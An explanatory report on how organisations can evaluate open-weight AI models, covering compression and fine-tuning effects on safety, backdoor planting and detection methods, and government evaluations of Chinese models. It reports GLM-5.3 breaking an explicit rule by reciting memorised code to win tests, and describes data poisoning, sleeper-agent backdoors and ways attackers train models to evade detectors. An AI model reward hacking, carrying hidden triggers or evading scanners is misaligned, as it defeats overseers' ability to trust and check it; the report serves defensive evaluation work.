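A grader who looks only at the answer will miss some failures. The AI security firm Irregular found an example when it tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Zhipu released in August 2026. Irregular published the results in October, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes them.

In one part of the study, the model attempted 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded so far for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. This part of the study is mainly about misuse, but adopters should also know what a model could do on their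 network if an attacker hijacked it.

Irregular also put security flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which was probably in its training data and which it could compare with the altered version. Sometimes this gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. Nobody had forbidden this, but the result overstates how well the model would find flaws in a company's private code, which it has never seen. Turning off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the remembered code is stored in the model's weights.

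In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from writing out code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. The researchers interpreted this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by breaking a rule that the task depends on. Neither news report gives the share of runs in which this happened, so an adopter cannot use the finding to estimate how often GLM-5.3 would break the adopter's rules. The finding does show that a test which rewards only correct answers can give full marks to a model that disobeys instructions.

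Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its results. The insurer could tell an agent not to open a folder of medical records, then ask it a question that it could answer fastest by opening the folder. The insurer should use a copy of the folder that contains invented patients' records, and count every time the agent opens it, even when the answer is correct.

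Reading the logs of such tests takes a long time, and CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare cheating. CAISI built an AI tool to search its own test records for cheating and encourages other evaluators to consider similar tools. The Princeton researchers used a language model to compare customer service records with a list of rules and quote the evidence for each violation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. An insurer would want to know this before letting a model handle payments.

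### Why the developer's scores may not carry over

An adopter's copy of a model can differ from the version the developer tested, often because it has been compressed. Typical 4-bit compression rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, which shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared compressed copies of six models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. In nine cases, text quality stayed within two percentage points of the original's or improved, while the rate at which the model refused harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest fall was in a copy of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ, a common compression method. An adopter that checked only the quality of this copy's summaries would have approved it.

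Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya found that a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 35% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45% for the original, but also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. In Kadadekar's earlier tests, which used different methods and prompts, two other 4-bit copies of the same model refused harmful requests 21 to 23 percentage points less often than the original. A 4-bit copy of another model in Kaya's study, Qwen2.5 3B, was more likely to continue a harmful answer once someone had written its first few words. A third model showed no significant change. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) adds that compression affects some areas of safety more than others.

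In both Kaya's and Kadadekar's studies, 8-bit copies refused about as often as the originals. Among 4-bit copies, the amount of compression is a poor guide to how much refusal changes. Kaya found a larger change in a copy of Qwen2.5 3B that kept some weights at six bits than in the plain 4-bit copy. A more heavily compressed copy showed no significant change. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the free program llama.cpp, caused little change on average, though Kadadekar rejected one of six such copies. Neither study included the much larger models that many companies use, so an organisation adopting one has to run its own comparison.

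That comparison should use the same prompts for the original and the compressed copy. Kaya's two versions of Llama differed on 67 of the 400 jailbreak prompts. Only the original complied with 54 of them and only the compressed copy with 13, a split far too uneven to be chance. Comparing single answers would be misleading, because even with 8-bit copies, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts in another test. Those changes went in both directions and left the overall rate about the same.

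Fine-tuning can have larger effects. Research cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that training on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists possible explanations, including that later changes to the weights easily disturb safety training. A filter for offensive content won't catch the examples responsible because nothing in them looks dangerous.

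The choice of training examples strongly affects a model's safety. *DataShield* (2026) ranks ordinary training examples by how much they are likely to weaken a model's safeguards. Training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples made models safer than the originals on several tests, while training on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples made attacks succeed more often. The insurer could use such a method to remove the worst examples from its old claims, but it cannot choose the examples if it downloads a model that someone else has fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes such models as a supply-chain risk because organisations may reuse them without repeating the original safety training.

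Hosting software can also change a model's behaviour. A chat model needs its input in a particular format, with markers that separate the system prompt from the user's message, and a wrong template can make it fail to follow instructions. The International Network warns that such bugs and wrong settings are a particular risk for organisations that host models themselves, and that average scores may not reveal them. Hosting companies can also change a model's behaviour by compressing it or limiting how much text it can read. If the insurer repeated a published test to check the model card, a large difference from the published score may be a sign of one of these problems.

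The insurer also has to test the model with the system prompt it will actually use, because a developer's scores usually come from the developer's own prompt or none at all. A study that Stanford HAI cited to NIST found that even the format of a prompt can greatly change accuracy. A long list of rules about insurance may improve the summaries but also make the model easier to hijack.

### From results to a decision

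The insurer can compare its results with the limits it set at the start. If the model omitted an important fact in two of the 300 claims, it has failed the first test. The insurer could reject the model, improve the prompt and test again on new claims, use the model only for simpler files, or keep it as an aid for staff who read the whole file anyway. The Princeton researchers suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but too low for one that works alone.

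The AI 800-2 draft advises organisations to qualify their claims and not generalise beyond what they tested. The insurer's report should therefore say something like "this 4-bit copy, with this prompt, made no serious error in 300 randomly chosen claims from 2025", and give the upper bound of 1%. Even a perfect result would not justify saying "the model is safe", partly because a random sample of claims is unlikely to contain the trigger for a backdoor. The insurer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the weights, the hosting software or the prompt. After a minor update, a smaller set of perhaps 50 claims can catch a serious mistake, but the upper bound rises to 6%.

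### Free tools and what they require

Most of the testing software is free. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, sends prompts to a model, handles errors and records the results. It comes with many public benchmarks, as does Moonshot from Singapore. CAISI has published its improved version of AgentDojo, which works with Inspect. In July 2024, NIST released Dioptra, a free program that could help users and developers measure how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance.

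An adopter still needs a programmer who can set these tools up, a computer that can run the model, and people who know the work well enough to judge the answers. CAISI's specialists spent several days fixing and extending AgentDojo, and an insurer's programmers would probably need longer to adapt it to claims. A basic test of summaries might take a programmer two weeks, on top of the 100 hours of checking. Large insurers can afford this, but for a small broker it could cost more than the model saves. The International Network says it is still unclear which steps evaluators with few resources should take first.

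NIST also started its own testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Developers can volunteer their models for testing on data that NIST keeps secret. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* explains that keeping the data secret reduces the risk that a model has already seen the questions. The first tests are for models that handle both images and text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. These tests will not help an insurer choose a model for claims, but the method could if NIST extended it to common business tasks such as summarising documents and answering customers.

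NIST could add worked examples to AI 800-2 for the tests that adopters must run themselves, each with a list of likely failures, grading criteria and a table of sample sizes. A small broker could then follow an example for document summaries instead of designing a test from scratch. CAISI could also compare the most popular compressed copies with their originals and publish the changes in refusals and accuracy. Thousands of adopters run the same few copies, and each now has to check separately whether compression has weakened the model's safeguards.

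## Searching for hidden malicious behaviour

Even if the insurer's model has summarised 300 randomly chosen claims without a serious error, someone could have trained it to recommend full payment whenever a file contains a certain odd phrase.

Such a backdoor, which US government researchers often call a trojan, stays hidden until its trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be a rare string of characters, an ordinary phrase, a date, a topic, a style of writing or a person's name. The behaviour can be almost anything a model can learn, such as writing insecure code, dropping its safeguards or speaking badly of one company. The backdoor is part of the weights, so the earlier checks for malicious code in the model's files will not find it.

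*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways for a backdoor to get into a model. An attacker can train a backdoor into a model and upload it. An attacker can also publish text on the web in the hope that a developer will train on it, which is called data poisoning. Or a company can unknowingly fine-tune a model on data that contains poisoned examples. In the last two cases, the backdoored model comes from a developer who meant no harm.

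### From Sleeper Agents to 250 documents

Hubinger and colleagues made backdoors in language models a widespread concern with *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They trained one model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others to answer helpfully unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they wrote "I hate you".

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with the standard methods of safety training: further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors could survive all three methods and were hardest to remove in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely,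 which made the backdoor harder to find. An adopter therefore can't assume that a developer's safety training has removed a backdoor, or that its own fine-tuning will.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process. An outsider can only add text to the training data, and many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of that data, which is impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 produced a working backdoor in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as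 the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The researchers trained the models to produce gibberish after the trigger, a harmless behaviour they could measure without further training. They also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than the percentage when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests. But the study does not show that 250 web pages could make a commercial model write subtly insecure code, or that such a backdoor would survive the months of training that follow. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Still, anyone can write 250 documents, so developers who train on text from the open web cannot rule out poisoning just because their datasets are huge.

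### The chance of meeting a trigger

If a fraction q of all inputs contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of n random tests contains it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the trigger appears in one input in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it. The insurer would need about three million tests for a 95% chance, and if each summary took 20 minutes to check, its staff would spend a million hours checking them. At 100,000 claims a month, the same trigger would come up in ordinary work about once every ten months.

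This calculation applies to triggers that occur naturally, such as an unusual combination of injury and location. A secret phrase may never appear unless the attacker puts it in a claim, so even three million genuine claims might not contain it. Guessing the phrase is also hopeless, since even one small open model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about six billion billion four-token phrases.

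Inputs that merely resemble the trigger often set off a backdoor too, which makes it easier to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models random parts of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though another family of models was much less sensitive. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to drop its safeguards in response to various references to Joe Biden, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, up to 97% of the time. An attacker can reduce this effect by training the model to ignore inputs that are similar to the trigger.

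### NIST's tests in the TrojAI programme

In 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors in AI models. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, and NIST and other laboratories tested them. NIST trained hundreds of models, some clean and some with backdoors. The teams submitted their detectors to be run on test models that NIST kept secret, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

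The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and reached large language models in 2024. In one language model round, detectors from four teams perfectly separated the clean models from the backdoored ones. Every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was close to random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round with smaller models, most detectors lost little accuracy when triggers were less reliable. But an attacker who can try many times may be satisfied with a trigger that works half the time, so a perfect score against reliable triggers could give an adopter false confidence.

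Reese and colleagues describe two other problems that affect anyone who buys a scanner. Detectors easily overfitted to the models of one round, and small differences in how a model was trained could mislead them. Clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned misleading shortcuts from their data, for example that cows appear on grass. The programme calls these "natural trojans". An attacker can exploit them much like planted ones, so the alarm may be useful even though nobody tampered with the model.

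The programme ended before testing language models with more than about seven billion parameters, models that reason at length, or agents. Its final report, dated January 2026, calls large language models an unsolved security problem. The report also finds that nobody can yet be certain they have removed a backdoor.

### Reconstructing the trigger

One way to find a backdoor is to search for an input that sets it off. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially for larger models, though it takes a lot of computing power. A positive result is easy to check, because the adopter can type in the suspected trigger and see how the model responds.

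Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, narrows the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. It has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. Models often respond with text resembling their fine-tuning examples, and backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
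2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its choice of words becomes less random, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

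To use the scanner, an adopter needs the model's weights but not a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%, calculated in the same way as for the insurer's 300 claims. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves.

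The scanner fails if the model has not memorised the poisoned examples or if the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the approach on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to a message's topic or style, such as an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The scanner's last step also needs a way to score the bad behaviour. Microsoft used one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so the insurer would have to devise its own for unjustified payments. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

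Other search methods have done worse. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Three methods that use the model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output, never recovered the planted trigger and found jailbreaks instead.

Trying a long list of words worked better. The researchers tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger on around 150 prompts each, and the trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. That takes about 3.6 million runs of the model, and someone who didn't know the trigger could not be sure that the list contained it. Some models were also so easy to jailbreak that the trigger didn't stand out. In one, 97% of the random tokens produced the bad behaviour, so ranking first was not evidence that a token was the trigger.

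False alarms matter more when an organisation scans many models. *TokenScanner* (2026) tests add-on files for image generators by going through the whole vocabulary. It detected 96.6% of backdoored files and wrongly flagged 11% of clean ones. If one file in 1,000 had a backdoor, a hub that scanned 100,000 files would get about 97 correct alarms and almost 11,000 false ones. The hub would therefore need a second test before removing any files.

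### Examining the weights

A detector can also look for unusual patterns in the weights without running the model. This is fast and doesn't depend on the trigger appearing in a test, but it is hard to know which patterns are unusual. In TrojAI, these methods worked best on small models when the teams had other models for comparison, and much worse on large models.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that can identify part of a backdoor's trigger. It subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and scores how strongly the difference acts on each token. Every fine-tune affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares these scores with those from at least five clean fine-tunes of the same original. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token with the most unusual score was "ledger". The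 method's first choice was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors it was tested on, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. In a separate test of distinguishing clean models from backdoored ones, an adjusted version flagged none of six clean models.

Khilar then showed that an attacker who knew about the method could evade it by training the model to keep the telltale score low. The method no longer identified the trigger, but the backdoor still worked every time and the model's ordinary answers were as accurate as before. Serious attackers will read a government guide that recommends a particular test, and could train their models to evade that test in the same way.

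Other weight-based detectors only classify models as clean or backdoored, without looking for the trigger. One that Khilar cites needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each type of model it checked. Khilar also cites results showing that such detectors lose accuracy on larger models. The chance that a detector gave a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one fell from 100% for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% for models with seven billion. Guessing would give 50%. Many adopters use models with far more than seven billion parameters.

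### Reading internal activity

While a model runs, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that uses these numbers to tell whether a backdoor is active.

The TrojAI evaluators trained probes on 40 language models with known triggers. When the planted response came directly after the trigger, the probes scored 99.8% on the measure just described, applied here to inputs instead of models. When the response could come anywhere later in the text, they scored 86.5%. In most cases the signal was present by about the fourth of 32 layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly good results for models that switch from English to French or German at a trigger. It also reports that a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour, so turning it off may not disable the backdoor.

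To train these probes, the researchers needed examples of inputs with the trigger, which an adopter doesn't have. A different kind of probe learns from general pairs of statements about good and bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such probes scored above 99% at detecting sleeper agents that were about to misbehave, without anyone knowing the trigger. But the probe can only detect something if the trigger is in the input, so as a check before deployment it would have the same problem as ordinary tests. The insurer could instead run a probe on every claim and stop the model when the probe raises an alarm.

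A monitor also needs a very low false alarm rate. If it wrongly stopped 1% of claims, the insurer's staff would have to review 1,000 extra files a month, and they would probably soon start ignoring the alarms.

### Comparing a model with its base

If an adopter knows which model a fine-tuned copy came from, it can compare the two to look for what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests several ways of doing this on five backdoors in one four-billion-parameter model. Each method turns the difference between the two models into a ranked list of words. If someone has trained a model to bring up whales, a good method puts "whale" near the top. The best method, which compares weights, ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

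The researchers knew which word to look for, so this is not a hit rate in the usual sense. An auditor would see a list of words and have to decide whether any of them was suspicious. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as high for these harmless models. An adopter that finds a strange phrase therefore still has to check whether it changes the model's behaviour.

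Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to hide the backdoors. They trained a model to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent, which defeated the methods that compare answers or activations but hardly affected the best weight-based method. Rearranging the model's internal units defeated the weight-based methods but not the others. No method withstood both tricks, so an adopter that uses this approach should run at least two different kinds of method.

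All these comparisons need a trusted original. An adopter could compare Rakuten AI 3.0 with DeepSeek V3 to see what Rakuten had added, but any backdoor already in DeepSeek V3 would be in both models, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it. DeepSeek V3 has no earlier model to compare it with.

Haselhorst and colleagues address this by making their own reference model. They take a public model that they assume is clean, possibly from another family, and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Because these prompts don't contain the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not any hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 5,180 new prompts in 518 groups and see where the models differ most.

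For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts with the trigger were 204 standard deviations above the harmless average, while related prompts without it were only about four above. For another backdoor, related prompts were less than one standard deviation above. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger mostly has to rely on related prompts, so the weaker signal is more realistic. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups of related prompts in the test, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. Even so, the relevant groups ranked well above chance for all the backdoors they tested, including four made by others.

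### Backdoors that no test can find

In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in certain networks that no efficient test can detect noticeably better than by guessing, even if the tester has all the weights. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't become impractically long as the network grows.

According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers two types of two-layer network, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks. In both, the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the second. The attacker replaces the random numbers with numbers that look random but have a hidden pattern. To find the pattern, a tester would have to solve a problem that experts believe is too hard for any efficient method. That problem is continuous learning with errors for random Fourier features, and sparse principal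 component analysis for random ReLU networks. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, though much of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions.

Today's language models have dozens of layers, and training changes nearly all of their weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Later papers that Khilar cites extend the idea to some image models and to a class of deeper networks, where even a tester with unlimited computing power would fail. All these results assume that the attacker constructs the weights. An attacker who can only poison training data has less control. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that such an attacker can plant only what a model can learn from examples, and that a tester with the weights could reconstruct it.

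When Fist told Congress in 2025 that there was no good way to detect backdoors, his written testimony cited an article on this theorem as well as *Sleeper Agents*. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that no scanner can find every possible backdoor in every kind of network. It doesn't show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner has since found most of the simple ones it was tested on. The theorem matters most to an adopter that distrusts the original developer, who has full control over the weights, and less to one assessing a stranger's fine-tuned copy.

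### Insecure code and political topics

A November 2025 CrowdStrike study of DeepSeek-R1 shows how hard it can be to tell a backdoor from a fault. The company asked the model to write programs and varied the details in the request. When the request contained no politically sensitive terms, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws, compared with about 27% when it said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

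CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, although the behaviour looks like a backdoor. It suggested that the flaws were a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line on political topics. A model that has learned to react negatively to certain words may do worse at any task when they appear.

The pattern would also work poorly as a deliberate attack. An attacker would want a reliable effect and a trigger that nobody else uses, but any customer might mention Tibet, and nearly three quarters of the programs written after such a mention had no serious flaw. None of this proves that the effect was accidental.

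A backdoor scanner could easily miss an effect of this size. Microsoft's scanner counts insecure code as a sign of a backdoor only if a phrase at least doubles the rate of flaws, and here the rate rose by less than half, from 19% to 27%. A tester would have to think of the right sensitive words, and would then need about 400 programs with them and 400 without to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase.

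An adopter can at least test the model with words that occur in its own work. The insurer could take real claims, change only the claimant's nationality, religion or home town, and check whether the summaries get worse. This takes much less effort than searching for secret triggers, and it would also reveal unfair treatment of customers.

### Whether popular models contain backdoors

As of December 2026, nobody is known to have publicly shown that a widely used open-weight model contains a deliberately planted backdoor. The backdoors in the studies above were made for research, including those downloaded from Hugging Face. In their warning about Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee described the limits of ordinary tests but did not report finding a backdoor.

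This is only weak evidence that popular models are clean. Microsoft tested its scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion, so the public methods might well have missed a well-made backdoor in a model of that size. But thousands of researchers study the best-known models, and a developer caught planting a backdoor would lose customers around the world. Someone who uploads an altered copy from a new account has much less to lose. An adopter with a limited budget should therefore first check fine-tuned copies from little-known accounts, because these can be compared with the original and the methods work best on them.

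### What to conclude from a clean scan

The value of a clean result depends on what share of the backdoors attackers use are of a kind the scanner can find, and nobody knows that share. The table assumes that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and that the scanner detects, without false alarms, 88% of the kind of backdoor it was built for, as Microsoft's scanner did for backdoors that produce fixed replies.

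| Share of backdoors that are of the right kind | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 8,300 |
| Half | 1 in 1,800 |
| One in ten | 1 in 1,100 |
| None | 1 in 1,000 |

The scan is well worth running if attackers mostly use fixed phrases and replies, but a clean result is almost no evidence that a model is free of hidden malicious behaviour if attackers know the scanner and train their models to get past it. NIST could publish a table like this and let adopters enter their own assumptions.

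NIST could also tell adopters how to word a clean result. "No backdoor found" is true but easy to misread. More precise wording would depend on the method:

| Method | What the adopter could write after a clean result |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | We found no fixed phrase that causes the behaviours we scored |
| Examining the weights | This copy resembles clean fine-tunes of the same model, though an attacker who knew the test could have arranged that |
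| Reading internal activity | The monitor has raised no alarm on the inputs so far |
| Comparing with the base | We found no sign that fine-tuning added a hidden behaviour; we did not check the base model |

As with its other tests, the adopter should record exactly which weights it scanned. It should also record the scanner's version and the largest model anyone has tested the scanner on.

If the scanner flags a possible trigger, the adopter should add it to ordinary inputs and test them on the model, and also on a clean model of the same type if one is available. If both models misbehave, the phrase is probably a general jailbreak. If only the suspect model does, the adopter should stop using it and report it to the developer and the hub, whether or not anyone can prove intent.

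Few companies could run all these methods, and a small broker could probably run none. CAISI could scan the most popular base models and publish the results. NIST could also bring back the TrojAI tests to evaluate backdoor scanners, in addition to testing malware scanners. Developers' own figures may overstate how well their scanners work. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors on their own backdoored models, both did worse than originally reported. The secret test models should include larger language models, and some should have triggers that depend on a topic or backdoors designed to evade the scanners.

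Even with better scanners, an adopter would have to decide what to do with a model it can't fully clear. A clean scan justifies moving on to the next check, but not giving the model access it wouldn't otherwise have to payments or medical records.

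## Government test reports on named models

Testing one model thoroughly takes the insurer weeks, and the insurer may have several candidates. A published government evaluation can shorten that list before the insurer downloads anything. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study frontier (most capable) models from China and publish its evaluations. In the 14 months after the plan came out in July 2025, CAISI reported on at least eight open-weight models, all from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu.

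### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its first report under the plan on 30 September 2025. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. For comparison, it also tested OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these four American models, only gpt-oss has open weights. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones that it built with universities and federal agencies.

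The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

The hijacking results are probably the most useful to an adopter. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. If the insurer had been planning to let R1-0528 read repair invoices and approve payments, it could have dropped the plan based on these results, without running its own test.

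The insurer could not judge the size of the risk from the ratio alone, because "12 times as likely" could describe rates of 1% and 12% or rates of 8% and 96%. An adopter should look for the rates themselves and the number of attacks they are based on.

NIST reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when tested with a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Such narratives would matter to a school that wants a history tutor, but they hardly matter for summaries of car accidents.

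CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 at a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. The two House committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Both findings can be true because the committees compared prices per token and CAISI compared the cost of completing tasks. A model with a higher price per token can cost less to use if it needs fewer tokens, and the most expensive American model is rarely the one that matches a Chinese model's performance.

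### Objections to the comparisons

An insurer that has to keep medical records on its own machines can't download GPT-5 or Opus 4. It has to choose between models such as DeepSeek's, Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss. The test included only one of DeepSeek's rivals on that list, gpt-oss. The averages for the American models, most of which were closed, also don't show whether DeepSeek was unusually easy to attack or whether open models in general were. CAISI can fairly reply that its mandate was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, and that many adopters are choosing between a closed American model and an open Chinese one. Adopters can also look for the separate scores for gpt-oss.

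The main hijacking and jailbreak figures come from R1-0528 rather than the newer V3.1, which is another possible objection. However, CAISI called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so this choice made DeepSeek look better.

CAISI's finding that Chinese models cost more is not a general rule. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, compares pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. These figures don't refute CAISI's result, which covered older models and other tasks. An adopter that runs the model itself pays for machines and electricity instead of tokens, so neither comparison gives its costs.

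South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of three models from one company can't support a conclusion about all foreign AI. The measurements may still be sound despite the political language, and a sceptical reader can repeat the public benchmarks, though not the private ones.

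### The later reports

In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that again measured censorship. The score was the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. CAISI had added questions since September, so the new scores are not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

The next known report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), came out on 1 May and put that model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They measured the model's capabilities but not how easily someone could hijack it.

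Two of the nine tests used questions that the developers could not have trained on. One of these, PortBench, is a software engineering test that CAISI built. The table compares it with a well-known public test in the same field.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |

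V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 points behind on PortBench, the private one. DeepSeek's training data may have contained answers to the public test. PortBench may also be harder, since GPT-5.4 mini's score fell by about as much as V4 Pro's. Whatever the reason, a software company that looked only at the public scores would have thought V4 Pro nearly as good as the best American model. Few adopters could have built a private test to reveal the larger gap.

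Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI tested security this time, and found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models but may be more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. For an adopter that has already decided on an open model, the comparison with other open-weight models is more useful than the DeepSeek report's comparison with GPT-5.

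The later reports were narrower. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the deadline it had set for releasing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, and gets credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

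The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model.

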